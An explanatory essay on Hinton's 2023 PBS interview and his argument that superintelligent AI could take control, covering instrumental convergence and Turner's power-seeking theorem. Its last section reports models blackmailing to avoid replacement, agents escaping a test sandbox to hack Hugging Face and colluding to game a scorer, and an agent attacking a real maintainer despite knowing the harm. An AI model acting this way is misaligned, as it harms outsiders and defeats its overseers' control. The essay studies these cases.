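# Geoffrey Hinton's PBS NewsHour interview with Geoff Bennett, May 2023

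## How Hinton changed his mind and left Google, up to 4 May 2023

On 5 May 2023, four days after news came out of his departure from Google, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke with Geoff Bennett for about eight minutes on the American television news programme *PBS NewsHour*. In the transcript, which Bennett and Cuevas published for PBS, Hinton names several dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and then gives an argument for one of them, that superintelligent AI (AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) might take control from people.

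Hinton was 75 and had spent 50 years working on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the network learns by changing these weights. The idea came from the brain and was unfashionable for a long time. When Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, most AI researchers wanted to write knowledge into programs as explicit symbols and rules, according to Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, which Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard.

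In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a three-page paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, which is now the standard way to train neural networks. Others had worked out versions of the method before, and Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea, but the paper made it widely known. An example goes into the first layer of units, each layer passes its results to the next, and an answer comes out at the end. The program compares that answer with the right one and gets an error, E. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating for every weight w how much E would change if w changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

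Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples. Computers in the 1980s were too slow for the method to achieve much. Hinton calculated for Rothman that if he had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the best AI systems of 2023 would have caught up with it in under a second.

In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, an eight-layer network that won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their three-person company for $44 million the next year, and Hinton worked part-time at Google for a decade, as CNN reported. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He received a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, after the interview.

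The systems that alarmed Hinton in 2023 were large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) summarises a CBS News report in which Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's, explained that developers train the network by showing it a few words and having it predict the next. Sceptics call the result glorified autocomplete. In Rothman's profile, Hinton replies that nobody has thought through what a really good autocomplete would need. To predict the next word very well, he argues, "you have to understand what's being said."

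### Why he had thought the brain was better

Hinton believed that brains were better than machines for "49 of the 50 years I was working on it", as he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for *The Spectator*. He thought of neural networks as "wimpy attempts to mimic the brain". He also assumed that the way to make them smarter was to make them more like brains, as he recalls in a later interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. These assumptions implied that human-level AI was a long way off.

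The timelines Hinton gave for advanced AI varied between interviews. He told CBS that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023), in its copy of the video's description, dates that interview to 1 March 2023. On 1 May he told Lazarus that many people expected machines to become smarter than humans in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". In late May he told NPR, the American public radio network, that his old estimate was 30 to 50 years and his new one was "maybe only five" (Allyn, *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*). On PBS he said only "quite soon", without giving a number.

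Five years looks like the near end of a range that still extended to about 20, so the two estimates don't show a drop from 20 years to five in under three months. Hinton was also estimating different things: "general purpose AI" for CBS, and something with greater general intelligence than a person for NPR. He had already made the large revision by March, when he stopped thinking of the matter as one for the second half of his students' careers.

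Hinton changed his mind partly because PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and he told Lazarus "that shocked me". According to Allyn, Hinton had told the joke to a Google chatbot himself while testing it. Rothman reports a similar episode with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and includes the joke. Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview, and he had composed the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT first said the line meant that Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the line compared the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. This is weak evidence, because the model needed a hint and somebody had probably made the same pun online before. But explaining a joke means finding the two meanings it plays on, and Hinton had not expected a program to do that so soon.

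The other prompt was quantitative, and he tried to explain it to Bennett.

### Thirty watts and a megawatt

Asked how human and machine intelligence compare, Hinton told Bennett that a brain runs on about 30 watts and has something like 100 trillion connections. A digital network uses "like a megawatt" during training and has only about a trillion connections, yet it can take in far more knowledge than a single human holds. Hinton took this as a sign of "a better learning algorithm than what the brain has got", meaning a better procedure for changing the connections.

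The brain uses far less energy in this comparison. Running a brain at 30 watts for 20 years, from birth to adulthood, takes about 5 megawatt-hours. One megawatt for 100 days comes to 2,400 megawatt-hours, more than 450 times as much.

Hinton's figure of one megawatt was also out of date. It fits GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, puts GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours, which is 54 days at one megawatt. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity research institute EPRI. Working from leaked data, a column for USENIX, a computing association, reaches a similar figure, with 25,000 chips in 3,125 servers that each drew 6.5 kilowatts for at least 90 days. That makes about 44,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run more than 8,000 brains for 20 years. Epoch AI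 estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 310,000 megawatt-hours, enough for about 59,000 brains over the same 20 years.

So Hinton understated the machine's energy use roughly twentyfold. His argument still holds, because he never claimed that machines use little energy. A developer can train a model once and then copy it at will, whereas every new person has to learn from scratch.

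### Copies that pool what they learn

On PBS, Hinton left out the part of his argument about copying, which he had made to Lazarus on 1 May and at a conference on 3 May. At the conference he said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

The mechanism is simple. A developer puts identical copies of one network on many machines and gives each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to fit what it has seen. The machines then average those proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. For N copies, each weight becomes

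w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

All the copies are identical again, and each has now learned something from the data the others processed. This works because each connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains have matching connections, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain.

Hinton likes to express the difference in bits. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that a network with a trillion connections exchanges on the order of a trillion bits each time its copies average their changes. A spoken sentence of 20 words has about 120 characters, and English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so the sentence carries about 100 bits. One update therefore carries about as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one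 every five seconds, without sleep.

That ratio overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the trillion numbers hardly move in a single update, and a sentence can change a lot in a listener who already knows the subject. Hinton himself has made a smaller claim, that machines are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", in a lecture abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. The pooling he described at the conference happens during training. The copies of GPT-4 that answered the public's questions in 2023 had fixed weights, so the other copies learned nothing from a conversation with one of them unless OpenAI later trained on it.

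In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to get computers to learn using as little energy as the brain does. He worked on analog chips that store each connection strength as a conductance in the circuit instead of as a number in memory. He told Rothman that such chips might cut the power needed from a megawatt to 30 watts. But no two chips are made exactly alike, and each learns to exploit its own quirks, so its weights would be useless on another chip. Hinton called the approach "mortal computing" because what a chip has learned is lost when it fails.

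Backpropagation does not suit hardware like this, because working backwards requires an exact description of what every unit did on the way forward. His Forward-Forward paper of December 2022 proposed a substitute in which the network runs forward twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond more strongly to the real data and less strongly to the false data, which can be done without a description of how the rest of the machine works.

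This method makes it hard to pass knowledge on. A new analog machine can learn from an old one only by imitating its outputs, much as a pupil imitates a teacher. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), which summarizes Hinton's Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023, calls this "a slow and painful process". According to the summary, backpropagation also scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy to make every copy of a model behave identically. Hinton had been looking for a way to save that energy, but he came to think that having identical copies was more valuable than he had supposed.

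### Whether machines have the better learning algorithm

The argument that Hinton did give Bennett is weaker. He argued that a network with a hundredth of the brain's connections holds more knowledge than a person does, so its learning procedure must be better than the brain's. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* that he had said much the same to *MIT Technology Review* that week. He later repeated the argument on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship quotes.

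The inference doesn't account for how many words each learner has taken in. Google's GLaM, a model from 2021, was trained on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 450 billion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words every day for 20 years takes in about 220 million. The model had about 2,000 times as much to learn from, so it ought to know more than a person whether or not it is better at learning.

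Hinton also had no measurement of how much more the models know than a person. GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" in Hamilton's report and a thousand times as much in Brown's. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton puts the figure for such chatbots at "thousands of times more" and attributes it to weight-sharing. If a model knows a thousand times as much as a person and was trained on as much text as GLaM, it learned about half as much per word as a person does. These numbers are far too rough to support either that conclusion or Hinton's.

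He may be right in one sense. A 20-year-old has lived for about 630 million seconds and has 100 trillion connections, or roughly 160,000 for every second of experience. A network with a trillion connections, trained on 600 billion tokens, has fewer than two per token. Relative to its experience, a brain has far more connections than a language model. Backpropagation could well be better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections, and the brain better at learning a lot from few examples. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a brain uses many of its connections to see, walk and keep its balance.

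Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that people who call neural networks slow learners are thinking of networks that start from scratch. He said a trained one such as GPT-4 can pick up something new very quickly, which Hamilton's paraphrase compares to the way a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student. This is a good reply to some of his critics. LeCun told Rothman that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took hundreds of thousands of hours of training. But that comparison leaves out the 16 or so years the teenager has already spent seeing and moving.

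It gives less support to the claim about algorithms. When a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, its weights don't change. Backpropagation set them earlier, during training on hundreds of billions of words. The finished network learns quickly, but that doesn't show whether the procedure that built it was efficient.

Progress since then has relied heavily on scale. EPRI reports that the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018, and that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 20 times as much as GPT-4. Better methods have also contributed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models in the same period with about a tenth of the computation that comparable American models needed. Computation is an imperfect proxy for data, though developers have generally increased the two together. None of this suggests that AI has a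 learning procedure that is better than the brain's at learning from limited data.

Hinton had a stronger argument, which PBS viewers did not hear. If thousands of copies of a model can read different things and merge what they learn, machines can come to know more than any person, even with a learning algorithm worse than the brain's.

### Leaving Google

*The New York Times* broke the news of Hinton's departure on Monday 1 May 2023. He had left the week before, shortly after speaking with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. His bleak remarks were the most widely quoted. He told the paper it was hard to see how to stop "the bad actors from using it for bad things", and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, as Fortune (2023) reported. The *Times* wrote that a part of him regretted his life's work. But he told Lazarus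 the same day, "I don't really have regrets", and said the decision to pursue the work was wise at the time because the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote.

On Twitter that day, he objected to one thing in the *Times* story, writing that its reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left in order to criticise Google. In the post, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about AI's dangers* (2023), he said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". He explained that praise to Lazarus, saying Google had built chatbots early but held them back until Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI left it, in his view, no choice but to release them.

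Hinton left Google partly because of his age, which the popular account of a scientist resigning in protest leaves out. "I'm 75," he told Lazarus, and technical work had become harder because it meant remembering all sorts of fine details. He also wanted to say good things about Google and thought he would be more credible from outside.

Bennett first asked Hinton on PBS what he could express now that he could not express as a Google employee. Hinton corrected the premise, saying he could have spoken freely, but "if you work for a company, you tend to self-censor", because you think about how your words will affect it. His record supports the claim that he could speak freely, since he was still at Google in March when he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years away. He now wanted to talk about the risks of superintelligent AI without having Google's interests in mind.

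## The interview of 5 May 2023 and its argument about takeover

According to the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Bennett began by reporting that Vice President Kamala Harris had met top executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the day before and told them they had a "moral obligation" to develop AI safely. Hinton joined from London.

When Bennett asked what the risks were, Hinton first listed several he did not plan to discuss. He said AI could produce so much fake news that "nobody knows what's true anymore". It could polarise people by getting them to click on things that make them indignant. It could also put people out of work, and though higher productivity ought to help everybody, the gains might go only to the rich. He also mentioned bias and discrimination. He said many other people talked about these risks, then turned to superintelligent AI "taking over control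 from people".

After Hinton compared the brain with digital networks, Bennett asked what smarter-than-human systems would do. Hinton thought the real question was what would motivate them, because they could easily manipulate people if they wanted to. He gave the example of asking a two-year-old whether it wants peas or cauliflower, when the child doesn't realise it could refuse both. He added that it is possible to "invade a building in Washington" without going there, just by manipulating people. He was alluding to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, which he names, along with Donald Trump, in Rothman's (2023) *New Yorker* profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*.

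Bennett asked whether wanting to manipulate people would require some form of sentience. Hinton said he had a lot to say about sentience but didn't want to confuse the issue with it. Four days later, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he complained that people who are sure these systems aren't sentient can't say what they mean by the word. That complaint doesn't settle whether the systems are sentient, but he was right that his argument doesn't depend on the answer, since a chess program protects its king without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

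Hinton then explained why an AI system might seek control, and Bennett asked what he had hoped the technology would do. Hinton gave the example of an AI doctor that could have seen a few hundred million patients, including many with the same rare disease as the person consulting it. He also expected better solar panels and predictions of floods and earthquakes, and said it would be a big mistake to stop development. When Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, Hinton replied, "It's the combination." He said that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, and that some of them would like to build in a rule to kill people of a particular kind. This danger is separate from takeover because a weapon following such a rule does what its owner intends.

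Bennett said that laws and treaties take years while AI advances every few months. Hinton said he had gone public to bring more resources and more creative scientists into the field. He expected countries to cooperate, since an AI takeover would threaten the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, as nuclear war did. When Bennett raised the criticism that these fears distract from present harms, Hinton said he wanted people to work on both. He didn't know whether people could turn back once AI was more intelligent than they were. It was "as if aliens have landed", he said, and people hadn't taken it in because the aliens "speak good English". He ended by asking for "more or less equal resources" for making AI more powerful and for keeping it under control. On 9 May he put the actual split at about 99 to 1.

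Hinton gave no probability or date for a takeover. His only indication of timing was "quite soon", for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. In the interview of 9 May he compared predicting the future to looking into fog, with a wall at about five years. He was describing how far ahead anyone can see, not forecasting that machines would overtake people within five years.

### The argument from subgoals to control

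Hinton gave the example of a system with the goal of getting someone to the airport. If it can set itself subgoals, it may decide to get a taxi. That subgoal is useful for little besides the trip, but others help with nearly everything, and Hinton thought a system would soon notice that getting more control is one of them. Having read Machiavelli and every novel ever written, it might then manipulate people into giving it more power. People "might not have a clue what's going on", he said.

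His argument has five premises:

1. People give AI systems goals.
2. The systems can set themselves subgoals.
3. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach.
4. A system much smarter than people can manipulate them into giving it control.
5. People may not notice in time to stop it.

If all five are true, a system with a reasonable goal might take control from people, even though nobody built malice into it.

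Premise 3 is plausible because money and access are useful for unrelated goals. One system might be looking for a treatment for a rare disease, another raising money for a museum, and a third calculating digits of pi. More money would buy laboratory tests for the first, advertising for the second and processors for the third. More access would help them too, whether to patient records, rich donors' email accounts or other people's data centres. None of the three has to value money or access for its own sake.

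The premise needs a qualification that Hinton gave in a later interview, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), where he says that more power would help an agent "other things being equal". They often aren't equal. Someone with a plane to catch calls a taxi rather than trying to buy the taxi company, because the company would cost far more than one ride is worth. Control is worth seeking only when gaining it takes little effort relative to the goal. Hinton worries that something much smarter than people would gain it easily.

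Hinton's argument also leaves out a sixth premise that it needs, that nothing else in the system's goals or training will stop it from seeking control once it has noticed how useful control would be. A bank clerk can know that the money in the vault would help with most of her goals and still not take it. Much of the serious disagreement with Hinton is about this premise.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

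The argument was 15 years old when Hinton made it on television. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives". He meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a condition that Hinton left out.

In the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He points out that the robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so if it values only chess, it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. On PBS, Hinton spoke only about control, but he later added survival. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to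 get more control.

Omohundro drew on economics to explain why an AI system would pursue its goal single-mindedly. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove inconsistencies like this. It would end up behaving as if it were maximising a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function.

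The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure of that step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he notes that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. This matters for large language models because developers don't build them around an explicit utility function.

Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent system's only final goal could be to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, and gaining better technology and more resources. Even an agent with the goal of making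 exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources indefinitely to check that there really were 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with any of its other goals.

Bostrom made the argument more carefully than Hinton had time to on television. An agent with no easy way to get extra resources may not find them worth pursuing. Rivals of similar power complicate matters further, in ways that he says people don't fully understand. But these qualifications did little to reassure him. If an agent cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal, its good behaviour doesn't show what it will do when it no longer needs anyone's help.

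### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim that Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for in words. It describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and his colleagues wanted to know what optimal policies have in common when the reward function varies.

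A small case shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a second junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. It then stays in that outcome forever, and only the value of that outcome counts. Suppose the four values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so

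P(the best outcome is on the right) = 3/4

Now suppose A is shutdown. The best policy then avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, although nobody included survival among the values. If the right path led to n outcomes, the fraction would be n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes.

The same holds for any four different numbers, whether or not they are drawn at random. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and the highest number falls on A in 6 of them and on the right path in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Roughly, if the options on one path include a copy of the options on the other, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the path with more options as favour the path with fewer.

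They also define power precisely, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

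One example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. For most reward functions, the policy that maximizes average reward over the long run still avoids the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different situations and a dead one can reach only "game over".

This is good support for premise 3, but it doesn't settle how trained models behave. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite settings, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. A 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly removes this restriction by extending the result to many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the system from one outcome to another.

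A bigger difficulty is that counting 18 cases out of 24 gives every case the same weight, whereas developers deliberately look for a reward function that makes the system behave well. If they could reliably make shutdown the best outcome whenever a person asks for it, the other cases wouldn't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that such reward functions may be hard to specify.

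A trained model also does not necessarily pursue the reward its developer used in training. Training changes the model's weights so that it behaves in ways that earned reward. The result could be a system that seeks reward, or one with a collection of habits that happened to earn it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore predicts that learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used to train them. Experiments are needed to find out how far they do so.

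Finally, an agent can gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone. A robot keeps its options open when it avoids breaking a vase, but also when it locks its owner out of the control room. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it away from others.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the whole argument about takeover. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes his response to Hinton in May 2023 that machines won't dominate people simply because they are smarter. He said that even among humans, the smartest aren't the most dominant. According to Business Insider, he later offered Albert Einstein as a counterexample. He also told Rothman that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone".

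LeCun had made the case at greater length in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence helps in reaching goals but doesn't supply them. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador conclude that people link intelligence with domination because humans descend from violent primates. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint about "parochial alpha-male psychology", quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016).

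This works against people who think that intelligence itself produces a lust for power, but Hinton isn't one of them. In July 2025, Nicholas Thompson put to him LeCun's view that people would have to design bad intentions into AI, and Hinton answered with the argument from subgoals. In Digital Watch's transcript he first says that language models will get a "self-preservation instinct" and then corrects himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." Bostrom had made the same distinction with tax returns, which most people fill out to stay out of trouble, though nobody has a drive to do it.

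LeCun and Zador's main premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are separate. They disagree with Bostrom about whether this is reassuring, and testosterone has no bearing on who is right. LeCun and Zador are reassured that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, while Bostrom worries that a system could therefore pursue a pointless or badly chosen goal with great skill.

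Orangutans show that a fairly intelligent creature can have goals without trying to control everything around it, so the usefulness of control doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent will seek it. But an orangutan may be unable to work out what it could do with more power. People, as Bostrom observes, usually seek far more resources than they need to live, although status and comfort explain some of that.

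LeCun also gave Rothman a better objection, that it will be "relatively easy" to design AI systems with objectives that align with ours. This directly contradicts the missing sixth premise. Hinton told Rothman that the research question is how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, "and nobody knows the answer."

### Which premises are logical and which are empirical

Premise 3 comes closest to being a matter of logic. If a goal takes time and resources to reach, more control will usually help, and Turner's theorem proves a precise version of this for a simplified world. Whether the benefits of control outweigh the drawbacks in a particular case is an empirical question.

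The first two premises depend on what developers choose to build. Two days before the PBS interview, at the conference Brown covered, Hinton said that "sooner or later someone will wire into them" the ability to create subgoals. He noted that some versions, such as ChatGPT, already had it. Experimental projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI were linking chatbots to other programs to carry out sequences of simple tasks. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, so both premises are now true of many systems.

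Premise 4 is empirical, and Hinton's two examples give it little support. A parent can fool a toddler partly because the toddler has only two years of experience and depends on the parent for everything. Adults can refuse to answer, ask a friend or walk away. In the Capitol example, Trump could influence a crowd because he was president and had millions of loyal followers, and Hinton didn't suggest that he was much smarter than they were. Trust and a large audience may matter more than intelligence. A popular chatbot can have both, so this doesn't show that AI is safe.

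Whether people would notice (premise 5) depends on how well they can monitor the systems and on whether the systems can hide what they are doing. Either the monitoring or the hiding could plausibly succeed, and Hinton's example of the peas and cauliflower doesn't show which would.

The unstated sixth premise, which matters most, is also empirical. LeCun expected engineers to solve the problem as they went along, and Hinton doubted that anyone knew how. Neither had much evidence in May 2023, because the agents needed to test the question barely existed.

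## What has been learned since about the dangers he named, 2023 to 2026

By 2025, AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps) were common, and researchers began to test whether an agent would do harm to reach an assigned goal.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known test came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American industry. It then came across messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

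When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the harmful behaviour almost vanished. So the embarrassing emails weren't enough by themselves to produce blackmail.

But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious option left, and some models may have recognized the setup. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use at the time, according to passages from its report reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

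### The incidents of July 2026

A year later, agents attacked real organisations. OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack with some safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the test environment off the internet, but the agents got online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private code and some internal data.

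Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then read about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it or tamper with it. Others wanted answers, or passwords and infrastructure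 that all the agents could share.

Later that month, a Claude model acted against people who had nothing to do with its test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set seven models a hacking challenge with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

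In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the rules. This only partly explains what the agents did, because they behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

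### Knowing that an attack would hurt someone

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" planted by the testers. If it had merely been mistaken, better evidence should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

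After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Järviniemi and colleagues still saw it attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit ban therefore greatly reduced the attacks, while evidence of harm had no effect on them that the researchers could detect.

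Five other models, two of them OpenAI's, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would hurt people. Depending on the model, possible harm appeared in the written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. That would also make monitoring harder, because someone reading the reasoning would find a plausible excuse.

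Newer Claude models attacked less often. In a simulated replay of a separate incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates it called concerning. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replay, Opus 5.5 made no attacks. But its reasoning more often mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation, and models that noticed this generally refrained from attacking. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear when a model thinks it isn't being evaluated.

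### Zeal or a search for power

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as causes. AISI likewise concluded that the agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been given. On this account, the agents pursued their tasks too aggressively but were not seeking power.

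They still fall within Hinton's argument, which begins with an agent zealously pursuing an assigned goal. A search for power would differ in that the agent gathers more than its present task needs and tries to keep what it has gathered.

There is some evidence of agents gathering resources. Some agents joined the Hugging Face attack to get passwords and infrastructure that they could share and that would help with many tasks. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. All of this still served the test the agents were working on. Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

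The blackmail experiment comes closer to Hinton's fear because the model acted to prevent its own replacement, but it was also the most artificial of the three cases. None of them shows an agent trying to hold lasting control over people. They are relevant to Hinton's unstated premise that nothing in a system's training will stop it from taking a useful but harmful step, and as of July 2026 training did not reliably prevent such steps.

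### How far AI can move an adult

Hinton compared people facing a superintelligent AI to a two-year-old choosing between peas and cauliflower. The AI systems available so far have less influence over adults than an adult has over a two-year-old, but more than any human persuader tested against them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it 15.9 points, and 26.5 points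 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, never added more than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computation would add only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after initial training.

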